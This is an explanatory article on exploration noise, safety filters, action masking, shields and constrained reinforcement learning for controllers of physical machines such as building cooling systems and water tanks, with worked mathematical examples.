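# Safety overrides and action gates for reinforcement-learning agents in live use

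## Why a learning agent acts at random and what can stop an action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called an agent learns a task by acting. It takes an action, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its later choices to raise its scores. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try several, usually by choosing partly at random. A poor choice in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but in a vehicle, a factory or a building it can waste money, break equipment or injure someone. Engineers therefore often switch off the randomness before putting the agent into use, or add a mechanism that can block or change an action before it reaches the machinery.

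### A cooling controller as a decision process

A controller that cools one zone of a building might read the room temperature, humidity, weather and time of day every five minutes, then set a chilled-water valve anywhere between 0% (shut) and 100% (fully open). The readings are the state, the valve setting is the action, and the reward is the score for one step. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel controller of this kind, whose reward subtracts points for discomfort, energy use and abrupt valve movements. The reward includes no bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller would then earn reward for keeping the valve shut while the rooms heated up.

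The agent's aim is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Ali and colleagues use 0.98, so a reward received in an hour (twelve steps) counts about 78% as much as the same reward received now.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real buildings fit this loosely, since a thermometer does not measure the heat stored in the walls. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), who ran an agent on the cooling plants of two real facilities, concede in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their sensor readings need not have the Markov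 property.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its action according to those probabilities at every step.

### Why learning needs the noise

Policy-gradient methods improve a stochastic policy directly. They raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it:

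$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. Most methods first subtract an estimate of the usual return from $G_t$, so that better-than-usual actions become more likely and worse ones less likely.

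The formula has no terms for the physics of the environment. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows why: the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the starting conditions, the environment's behaviour and the policy's choices, and only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore learn to cool a building without a model of the building, but it learns only by comparing actions it has tried.

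For a continuous action such as a valve setting, the policy is usually a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can depend on the state. Suppose the mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The agent draws an action $a$ of 46%, and the following hours go better than usual. The update to the mean is proportional to $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so the mean moves up. If the agent always chose exactly 40%, $a-\mu$ would always be zero, and the data would not show whether 46% was better.

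According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), positive returns also shrink the spread, $\sigma$, and negative returns increase it. Strictly, that holds only for actions drawn within one standard deviation of the mean; a positive return for an action further out increases $\sigma$. Still, a policy that has found good actions will tend to reduce its exploration noise, the randomness that lets it discover better ones.

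An agent with a short list of actions, such as five valve settings, usually uses a softmax policy. The policy gives each action a score $h$ and sets the action's probability to $e^{h}$ divided by the sum of $e^{h}$ over all actions. No action ever gets a probability of exactly zero, but learning can nearly stop. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives that the change in the chosen action's score scales with one minus its probability, a factor of only 0.01 when the probability is 99%. A rare action gets a large update when it is chosen, but at one chance in 10,000, a controller that acts every five minutes would try it about once in five weeks. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, where further training had little effect once the model's randomness was almost gone.

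The formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions, which makes the method on-policy. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions chosen some other way, such as those in an old thermostat's logs. The difference matters when an override changes what the agent does.

### Three ways to run an agent in service

In deterministic deployment, the operator freezes the policy and switches off the noise, so the cooling agent always uses its mean setting. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) calls this common practice and says that stochastic controllers typically fall short of industrial standards of reliability, safety and traceability. An unlucky draw can no longer cause a harmful action. But the deployed policy differs slightly from the trained one, and its errors are systematic: if the mean setting is too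 low for humid mornings, the room overheats every humid morning. The frozen policy also doesn't adapt when a tenant moves in with a rack of computers. Where the agent sees only part of the state, as in most buildings, a stochastic policy can be provably better than any deterministic one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the reasons for using policy gradients.

A frozen policy can also run with random noise in its actions. A controller that draws a valve setting every five minutes makes 105,120 draws a year. If one draw in 10,000 is harmful, the operator should expect ten or eleven harmful settings a year. The agent learns nothing from them because its policy is frozen.

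An agent can also keep learning while in live use. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day and let it occasionally pick an exploratory action. This is the only arrangement in which random actions in live use lead to improvement, but it also has the most risks. The random actions are still a risk in themselves. Because the policy changes, earlier safety tests no longer cover the controller in use. A faulty sensor now corrupts what the agent learns as well as how it acts. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which deals with robots that keep changing in service, adds that after any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup controller, detection errors, response delays and the chance of recovery must be checked together again.

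### Why a limit on average cost is not enough

One response is to put safety into the learning problem itself. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the reward, and the agent must maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost under a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

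*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prevalent formalism in the field. Its weakness is that it limits only the average cost across runs. Suppose the cost is 1 for each five-minute step above 27 °C, each day is one run, there is no discount, and the average cost may be at most 2. A controller that lets the room run hot for ten minutes every afternoon meets the limit. So does one that keeps the room cool enough on 99 days out of 100 but leaves it too hot for 200 steps, nearly seventeen hours, on the remaining day. That one day would be unpleasant in an office, but it would ruin the stock in a room full of medicines. The survey gives the example of a robot arm, where a single excess of torque can permanently damage the motors.

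In theory, a limit of zero on the average cost would rule out violations, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But a Gaussian policy gives some probability to every range of settings, and a softmax policy gives some to every action on its list. If any available action breaks the limit in a state that the agent visits, neither policy can meet a limit of zero while its noise is on. Either the noise must be turned off or something outside the policy must block the action.

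Switching the noise off may cause the agent to break a cost limit. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy under several such limits may have to be random, because a mixture of actions can meet all of them even when each action alone would break at least one.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter formulation that bounds the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, so that low costs earlier cannot offset danger later. The best policy may then depend on how the agent reached its current state, and an unlucky draw can still exceed the bound because the bound applies to an expectation. A limit that must hold at every step is harder for a learning algorithm to respect, and engineers often enforce it with an external mechanism.

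### Where an override can sit

An override is any mechanism outside the policy that blocks, replaces or alters an action before it takes effect. Control engineers often speak of a safety filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, divides this filter into a monitor that checks each proposed command and an intervention that changes the unsafe ones.

Many overrides rely on a safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. A state can be within the limits now and still be outside the safe set. For example, a room at 26.9 °C on a hot afternoon with the valve shut is outside the safe set if it will pass the 27 °C limit whatever the controller does next.

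Action masking works before the choice. The mask strikes unsafe settings off the list, and the agent draws from the rest. The next two work after the choice. Action replacement swaps an unsafe setting for another one known to be safe, either a random one or a fixed failsafe such as a fully open valve. Action projection moves it to the nearest safe setting. The three leave different traces, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out for policies in general. Suppose the room is warm and the two lowest of five valve settings are unsafe:

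| Valve setting | Agent's own probability | After masking | After random replacement | After failsafe replacement | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 57% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 29% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions. Projection shifts probability to the boundary of the allowed range, and a failsafe shifts it to a single action, so those actions are executed more often than the agent's policy would choose them. After replacement or projection, the executed actions no longer follow that policy, which complicates on-policy learning.

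A gate lets an action through only if a measured or estimated quantity is on the right side of a threshold. For example, the valve may close below 30% only while the room is under 25 °C, or only while a safety critic (a learned estimate of the risk of a later violation) stays under 1%. When the gate blocks an action, another mechanism must supply a replacement. Ali and colleagues use a simpler device, a fixed rate limit that lets the valve move at most ten percentage points per step, whatever the agent proposes. This limit is a projection, and learning cannot loosen it. It prevents sudden jumps, but the agent can still close the valve steadily over fifty minutes.

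A shield is an override computed from a model of the environment and a written safety rule, with a proof that the rule holds if the model is right. It can act as a mask or as a replacement. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes absolute shields, which hold whatever the environment does, from probabilistic ones, which keep the risk of each action below a chosen threshold. For the cooling agent, the rule might be "never above 27 °C", and the model would describe how fast the room warms at each valve setting. If the model leaves out the afternoon sun, the proof doesn't guarantee that the real room will stay within the limit.

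A fallback controller, such as a building's old thermostat loop, takes over when the agent's action is refused and may keep control for some time. According to *Physical AI*, a safe handover requires a state from which recovery is still possible, enough lead time for sensing and switching, and a rule for returning control without constant toggling. If chilled water needs twenty minutes to cool the room, a switch at 27 °C comes twenty minutes late. A shared sensor can defeat any of these designs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter fed the same corrupted data as the agent can reproduce the agent's mistake, for example if both read the same broken thermometer.

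### Measures and kinds of evidence

Studies often report return, violations and the intervention rate. Return measures how well the task goes. A good fallback can raise the return of a poor agent, so it matters whether return was measured with or without the override. Violations are breaches of the safety limit. Researchers may count the steps or the whole runs with a violation, during training or afterwards, and a low figure for one of these counts does not imply a low figure for another. The intervention rate is the share of steps on which the override changes the agent's action.

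The intervention rate is informative only alongside the violations. In the table, replacement and projection intervene on 30% of steps and masking on none, although all three forbid the same two settings. A falling rate may mean that the agent has learned to avoid danger, or that someone has loosened the gate. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

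Evidence on noise and overrides comes from mathematical proofs, simulations, trials on physical machines and tests of learned gates. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including rare ones that no test would reach, but it cannot show that a given building meets them. Experiments in simulation can isolate an override's effect by repeating the same task hundreds of times with and without it. Their results describe the simulator, however, which can be wrong in basic ways. In one that Ali and colleagues built from hotel logs, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. Trials on physical machines avoid this problem but allow far fewer repetitions. Tests of learned gates measure how often a risk estimate passes a dangerous action or stops a harmless one.

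Records from live systems are the most relevant evidence for an operator. Some come from shadow operation, which logs the agent's advice without acting on it. These records show what the agent would have done, but not what would have happened as a result. When the agent does control the system, the records show real outcomes, but there is usually no comparable system that ran without protection, and the records often cover too short a time for the rarest failures to appear.

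## Mathematical results on exploration noise and on switching it off

Suppose an agent sends commands to a machine, and a command above 1.0 damages it. The agent's policy is Gaussian with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, so the limit lies three standard deviations above the mean. A single draw crosses it with probability $p$ of about 0.135%, or once in 741 draws. Over $n$ independent steps, the chance of at least one crossing is

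$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which comes to about 74% for 1,000 steps. The result is very sensitive to the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation | Distance from mean to limit, in standard deviations | Chance of crossing on one step | Chance of at least one crossing in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.075 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 74% |
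| 0.15 | 2 | 1 in 44 | over 99.99% |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 | over 99.99% |

Halving the noise from 0.10 to 0.05 makes a likely accident very unlikely. To keep the chance of any crossing at 1%, the standard deviation must be about 0.070 for 1,000 steps and 0.053 for a million, so running a thousand times longer requires only about a quarter less noise. These figures assume the mean stays at 0.7. If the agent learns that working at 0.9 brings more reward, noise of 0.10 crosses the limit on 16% of steps.

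Setting the standard deviation to zero removes every crossing that the noise causes. Several theorems put bounds on how much return this can cost.

### Noise on actions and noise on parameters

In their 2024 paper on deterministic deployment, Montenegro and colleagues add noise in one of two ways to a deterministic rule $\mu_\theta$ that maps each state to an action. With action noise, the agent plays $\mu_\theta(s_t)+\eta_t$, drawing a new $\eta_t$ at each step. With parameter noise, the agent adds noise to the rule's parameters $\theta$ once, at the start of a run, and then follows the resulting rule without further randomness until the run ends.

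A cooling rule might open the valve by 20 percentage points for each degree above 22 °C. With action noise, the valve moves randomly around the setting the rule gives every five minutes. With parameter noise, the agent might use 18 points per degree all Monday and 23 all Tuesday.

Action noise and parameter noise spread risk differently. Suppose the disturbed parameter is an amount that is added to every command and stays the same throughout a run, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 0.7. A run of 1,000 steps then has only a 0.135% chance of crossing the limit, compared with 74% under action noise, but a run that crosses it does so on all 1,000 steps. The expected number of crossings is 1.35 per run in both cases. Parameter noise is safer if a single brief crossing ruins the machine, and action noise is safer if only a long overload does.

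The theorems cover "white" noise, which has mean zero, is independent from one draw to the next and has an expected squared length of at most $d\sigma^2$. Here $d$ is the number of actuators for action noise, or the number of policy parameters for parameter noise. The noise level $\sigma$ must stay the same in every state and throughout training.

### How much return the switch can cost

Write $J_A(\theta)$ for the expected return with action noise and $J_D(\theta)$ for the return of the same rule with the noise off. The main assumption is that small changes in the actions cause only proportionate changes in the return. More exactly, changing the action at step $t$ by a distance $x$ changes the expected return by at most $L_t x$, and $L$ is the sum of all the $L_t$. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. The first result is then

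$$|J_D(\theta)-J_A(\theta)|\le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

The noisy return is an average of noise-free returns over all the disturbance sequences the noise might produce. Each disturbance $\eta_t$ shifts the return by at most $L_t$ times its length, and the expected length of a white-noise draw is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Summing over the steps proves the bound.

An operator also wants to know how the deployed policy compares with the best deterministic one. Training maximises the noisy return and so finds some $\theta_A$, while the best noise-free parameters are $\theta_D$. In going from $J_D(\theta_D)$ to $J_D(\theta_A)$, one can lose $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ by switching the noise on at $\theta_D$. Moving to $\theta_A$ with the noise on loses nothing, because $\theta_A$ is the best choice there. Switching the noise off again can lose another $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Hence

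$$J_D(\theta_D)-J_D(\theta_A)\le 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

No proof could remove the dependence on $\sigma$, because Montenegro and colleagues construct a problem in which the loss is at least $0.28\,L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. The reward rises with slope $L$ to its peak at action 0, then falls with slope $L/2$. An agent with noise does better with its mean action slightly above 0, because the reward falls more slowly on that side. With $L=1$, a peak reward of 1 and uniform noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best mean is 0.058. When the noise is switched off, the agent still takes action 0.058 and receives a reward of 0.971. The loss of 0.029 is about a seventh of the upper bound, 0.2.

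The bounds show how the loss scales, but they rarely give a useful number. The paper's formula for $L$ contains the term $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, because a disturbance now can affect every later reward. With the hotel controller's discount factor of 0.98, that term is 2,500. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the other constants in the formula equal 1, then $L$ is 2,550. Noise of 0.02 on one actuator then gives a bound of 102 on the loss, which is more than the difference of 100 between the best and worst possible returns.

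The same three results hold for parameter noise, except that $d$ is the number of policy parameters and a different constant replaces $L$. A neural network with 10,000 parameters has $\sqrt{d}=100$, whereas action noise on a single valve has $\sqrt{d}=1$. However, gradient estimates from action noise become more erratic in long runs.

### How much training smaller noise requires

If the loss is proportional to $\sigma$, the obvious remedy is to train with very little noise, but the agent then learns slowly.

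To put a number on this, Montenegro and colleagues assume weak gradient domination: wherever the gradient of the return is close to zero, the policy is within some amount $\beta$ of the best. This rules out bad local optima, in which a learner would get stuck. They then bound the number of training runs needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target. For action noise, leaving out logarithms and a constant from the gradient assumption, the bounds are:

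| | Noise fixed at $\sigma$ | Noise set in proportion to $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, if rewards and dynamics are smooth | $\dfrac{d}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^3}$ | $\dfrac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\varepsilon^5}$ |
| Training runs, without smoothness | $\dfrac{d^2}{\sigma^4(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^3}$ | $\dfrac{d^4}{(1-\gamma)^{13}\varepsilon^7}$ |
| Loss left after switching off the noise | $\varepsilon+\beta+3L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ | $\varepsilon+\beta$ |

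"Smooth" means that the slopes of the reward and of the log-probabilities of the next state also change gradually with the action. The right-hand column follows from the middle one because the noise must shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$ to make the $3L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ term as small as $\varepsilon$. Replacing $\sigma^2$ by a multiple of $\varepsilon^2$ turns order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ into $\varepsilon^{-5}$, and replacing $\sigma^4$ by a multiple of $\varepsilon^4$ turns it into $\varepsilon^{-7}$.

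Halving $\sigma$ halves the loss caused by the noise, but it raises the bound on training runs by a factor of four in the smooth case and sixteen otherwise. A bound of 10,000 runs would become 40,000 or 160,000. One factor of $1/\sigma^2$ comes from the gradient estimate, because the update contains the term $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, whose typical size is $1/\sigma$ and whose variance is therefore $1/\sigma^2$. The other factor of $1/\sigma^2$ arises when the problem itself is not smooth, because the only smoothing then comes from the noise, and less noise gives less smoothing.

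If an operator instead halves the target error and adjusts the noise to match, the upper limit on the number of runs needed for training rises by a factor of 32 or 128. These limits are very loose. At a discount factor of 0.98, the term $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$ alone is nearly $10^{17}$. Montenegro and colleagues present the results as proof that convergence is possible, not as a recipe for choosing $\sigma$. In their simulations, intermediate noise levels produced the best deployed policies.

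Engineers rarely keep the noise fixed. They start with a lot and reduce it, or let the agent learn $\sigma$ with its other parameters. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025) analyse both approaches in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*. Their schedule trains in phases, lowering the noise by a preset formula and starting each phase from the parameters found in the last. It reaches the best deterministic policy in order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ runs, the same order as fixed tiny noise, but doesn't have to start with tiny noise. Learning $\sigma$ jointly takes only order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ runs, but the proof needs stronger assumptions and guarantees only the best stochastic policy. A schedule therefore gives a better guarantee than a learned $\sigma$ to an engineer who plans to switch off the noise.

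### What a hard limit does to the theorems

All of these results depend on the return changing gradually with the action. The 2024 paper derives that property by assuming that the reward and the logarithm of each next state's probability are both Lipschitz in the action. The second assumption is demanding because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a next state that is possible after one action must be possible after every action.

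The theorem does not cover collisions. Suppose a robot arm touches a wall whenever its command exceeds 1.0. The probability of contact jumps from zero to one at that point, so no finite constant can bound its rate of change. Let the reward equal the command up to 1.0 and −100 above it. The best noise-free command is exactly 1.0, which earns 1. With any noise around a mean of 1.0, half the draws hit the wall and the average reward is about −50. The gap between noisy and noise-free return is therefore about 50 however small $\sigma$ becomes, whereas under the theorem it would shrink to zero.

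Random disturbances in the machine can blur such a jump into a steep slope, but this helps little. If disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 blur a penalty of 100, the slope reaches about 4,000. With exploration noise of 0.1, the bound on the loss is then about 800, eight times the penalty.

In the wall example, training with noise leads to an error on the safe side. The mean that earns the most under noise is about 0.65 with $\sigma=0.1$ and about 0.82 with $\sigma=0.05$, so when the noise is switched off, the arm stays well clear of the wall and earns less than it could.

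Other hard limits have the opposite effect. For example, a fan might resonate, and damage itself, in a band of speeds 0.001 wide around 0.5. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance from 0.5 outside the band, and −5 inside it. An agent with noise of 0.1 and a mean speed of 0.5 lands in the band on only 0.4% of steps, so 0.5 is its best mean, with an average reward of about 0.90. If the noise is switched off, the fan always runs at its resonant speed and earns −5 per step, although a speed just outside the band would earn almost 1. The agent's good training record would not reveal this problem, because the noise kept the fan out of the band on almost every step.

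When a system has sharp limits, a return measured with exploration noise is poor evidence that the policy is safe without it, so the deterministic policy needs to be tested separately.

### Cliff walking

The best-known example of an agent learning a path that suits its exploration noise is cliff walking, from *Q-learning*, a section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, with a cliff along the edge between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest route runs right beside the cliff. The agent picks a direction at random on 10% of its moves.

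Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms that estimate the value of each move, using a task in which an agent must walk past a cliff. Q-learning, which is off-policy, assumes the agent will act perfectly after the move, while Sarsa, which is on-policy, assumes it will keep making some random moves. An agent trained with Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and its random moves sometimes take it over. An agent trained with Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge and scores better during training.

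An agent beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of stepping off on each move, since one in ten moves is random and one direction in four is fatal. Over ten squares along the edge, the chance of a fall is 22% and the expected penalty is over 20 points. Walking one row further away adds only two moves, so the detour is clearly worthwhile while the noise is on, but it loses two points on every trip once the noise is off.

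Neither algorithm is a policy-gradient method, but policy-gradient methods, like Sarsa, score each action by what follows under the noisy policy. If learning stopped and the noise were then switched off, the agent would stay on the detour. Sutton and Barto point out that both algorithms end up on the shortest route if the share of random moves falls gradually during training. The phased schedule described above applies the same idea to policy gradients.

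The shortest route may not be the one an operator should want. *On-Policy Learning*, from another textbook, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. A real robot might fall because of its own random choices, but also because it slips or misjudges a distance. If the simulator left out those errors, a policy trained with exploration noise still has some margin for them, unlike a policy tuned to the noise-free optimum. The size of that margin is accidental, however, because it depends on the exploration noise, which nobody chose to match the slipperiness of the floor.

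### Cost limits after the noise goes off

A more deliberate way to keep an agent away from danger is to give it a limit on expected cost. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory of 2024 to this case. Their algorithm attaches a price $\lambda_i$ to each cost and looks for a balance in

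$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_0(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(J_i(\theta)-b_i)-\frac{\omega}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$$

where $J_0$ is the negative of the return, $J_i$ is an expected total cost and $b_i$ is its limit. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and adjusting the prices, which rise while a cost is over its limit. The last term, with its small weight $\omega$, keeps the prices from growing or oscillating without end.

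Because of that last term, each price at the balance point equals the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, divided by $\omega$, so a positive price requires a small violation. The paper bounds the expected violation by $4\varepsilon+\omega\|\lambda^*\|$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far training still is from the balance point and $\lambda^*$ is the vector of ideal prices without the last term. Training against a stricter limit can compensate for the violation. If the true limit is 2, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $\omega$ is 0.1 and $\|\lambda^*\|$ is 3, the bound is 0.5, and training with a limit of 1.5 keeps the expected cost within 2. Nobody knows the ideal prices in advance, but any policy that meets the limits with room to spare gives an upper bound on them.

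Switching off the noise changes each expected cost by at most another $L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, by the same argument as for the return. An operator who can estimate $L$ can tighten the limit by that amount too.

The guarantee on overall performance is weaker. Switching off the noise adds an error that grows with the size of the Lagrange multipliers, which the algorithm only keeps below a cap proportional to $1/\omega$. The error therefore behaves like $\sigma/\omega$, and it stays constant when both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as Montenegro and colleagues suggest. The number of runs is then of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ to $\varepsilon^{-8}$, depending on how strongly the gradient indicates that a better policy exists. Shrinking $\sigma$ like $\varepsilon^2$ would make this error vanish, but by their formula the worst case would then be $\varepsilon^{-10}$. That is still fewer runs than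 the order $\varepsilon^{-18}$ needed by an earlier algorithm that learns a deterministic policy directly, without a model of the environment, and relies on the environment's randomness to reach new situations.

Even in the best case, the result limits only an average at the end of training, so it doesn't cover what the agent does while learning. Hard limits are a problem for this result too. If every step above 27 °C has a cost of 1, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at 27 °C, and in a system with little natural randomness the expected cost can jump as well.

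The proof also assumes that a balance point exists among deterministic policies, which excludes a whole class of problems. Consider a valve that can only be open or shut, where opening it earns 1 but is allowed at most half the time on average. Deciding by coin flip earns 0.5 on average and stays within the limit, while the best deterministic policy within the limit, always keeping the valve shut, earns nothing. Penalizing each opening doesn't lead to a stable deterministic policy at any penalty size, because the agent always opens the valve when the penalty is below 1 and never opens it when the penalty is above 1.

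### When the best policy is random

If an agent observes the full state, has no cost limits and faces no opponent, at least one optimal policy is normally deterministic, so the only reason to add noise is to learn. Agents in live use often observe much less than the full state.

In a simple example, a robot is in a corridor of three squares, with its charger in the middle. It starts at either end with equal probability. Both ends look the same to its sensors, and it has no memory. If it moves towards the charger, it reaches it in one move, and if it moves the other way, it bumps harmlessly into the wall. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor is 0.98.

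A deterministic robot must do the same thing at both ends. If it always moves right, it reaches the charger in one move from the left end and bumps into the wall forever from the right end. Its expected return is the average of −1 and −50, or −25.5. A robot that picks its direction by coin flip needs two moves on average and has about a one-in-a-million chance of still being stuck after twenty moves. Its expected return is −1.96.

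Training with policy gradients might well find the coin flip, or something close, such as 51% right and 49% left. If that policy is then deployed deterministically, the robot always makes the more likely move and gets stuck in half of all runs. The 2024 theorems don't rule out this failure, because they compare the deployed policy with the best deterministic one, which does just as badly in this corridor.

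As the discount factor approaches 1, the deterministic robot's return falls without limit, while the coin-flipping robot's stays near −2. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed more generally that the best random policy without memory can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin.

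This result depends on the robot having no memory. A robot that remembers its last move can do better than the coin flip by trying right and then left, which takes at most two moves and 1.5 on average. For many machines with poor sensors, it is therefore better to give the policy a record of recent readings and actions, so that switching off the noise does less harm. Where that isn't practical, the policy can keep some randomness without the dangers of Gaussian noise, for example by flipping a coin between two moves that an engineer can check beforehand.

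Memory does not help a deterministic agent against an opponent who can work out its rule. Suppose a security robot checks one of two doors each night. If an intruder can predict which door it will check, he uses the other one and is never caught. If the robot flips a coin to choose, it catches him half the time, even if he knows its program.

Entropy-regularised learning rewards randomness directly by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$. The entropy is zero when the policy is certain to choose one action and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2022) that this bonus makes a policy robust to certain changes in the rewards and in the environment.

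The idea already appears in a single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0.8. Let an adversary reduce the two rewards by $u_1$ and $u_2$, where a negative number is an increase, as long as the average of $e^{u_1}$ and $e^{u_2}$ is at most 1. The worst the adversary can do to a policy is to bring its expected reward down to

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\text{entropy}-\ln 2$$

A policy that maximises the expected reward plus the entropy bonus therefore also maximises its worst-case reward. It picks the better action 55% of the time and earns 0.91 without interference and at least 0.905 when the adversary interferes. Always picking the better action earns 1 without interference, but the adversary can reduce that to 0.31.

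The protection covers a particular set of changes. In this example the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other, but a broken sensor or a jammed valve need not follow that rule. Still, switching off the noise in an agent trained with an entropy bonus discards whatever robustness the bonus provided. It may not recover much ordinary return either. According to Montenegro and colleagues, the objective with the bonus is even further from the best deterministic performance, which is the main reason they leave entropy-bonus methods out of their analysis.

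## Safety proofs for shields computed from a finite model

Engineers can prove that a shield blocks forbidden actions, even early in training, if they can write down a finite model of what the environment may do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how a computer can construct such a shield from a written rule.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heating bill low, without knowing in advance how the bill depends on the water level. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

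### Building a shield for the water tank

Engineers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language in which $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the part about closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{closed})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed}\wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A standard algorithm turns the whole rule into an automaton, a diagram with a finite number of states and arrows between them. The automaton tracks how long the valve has held its setting and moves to an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. The method covers only safety rules, such as "the tank never overflows", whose violations always show up after a finite time. It does not cover "the tank is full at some point",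 because no finite record can prove that false.

A second automaton models the environment coarsely by listing which water levels can follow which. It contains no probabilities or heating costs. It must include every behaviour that occurs in the real tank, and it may also include behaviour that never occurs there.

The computer then combines the two automata into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model, and the tank's game has 602 states. The agent picks the valve setting, and an imagined opponent picks any inflow and demand that the model permits. The agent wins if play never reaches the error state.

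To find out where the agent can win, the computer works backwards from the bad states. It adds every state from which the opponent can force play into a bad state whatever the agent does, then every state from which the opponent can force play into one of those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. For the tank, in whole litres, this gives:

| Seconds the valve must still hold its setting | Too high if the valve is open | Too low if it is closed |
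|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 or more | 0 |
| 1 | 98 or more | 1 or less |
| 2 | 96 or more | 2 or less |
| 3 | 94 or more | 3 or less |

Each extra second can add 2 litres if the valve is open or drain 1 litre if it is closed. The last row applies when the agent tries to switch the valve. Opening it commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which is safe at 93 litres, since $93+3\times2=99$, but not at 94. Closing it commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, which is safe at 4 litres, since $4-3\times1=1$, but not at 3.

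The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4 litres. It also forces a switch at the last moment, closing an open valve at 98 litres and opening a closed one at 1 litre. An open valve lets in at least as much water as users can draw off, so the level cannot fall, and the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

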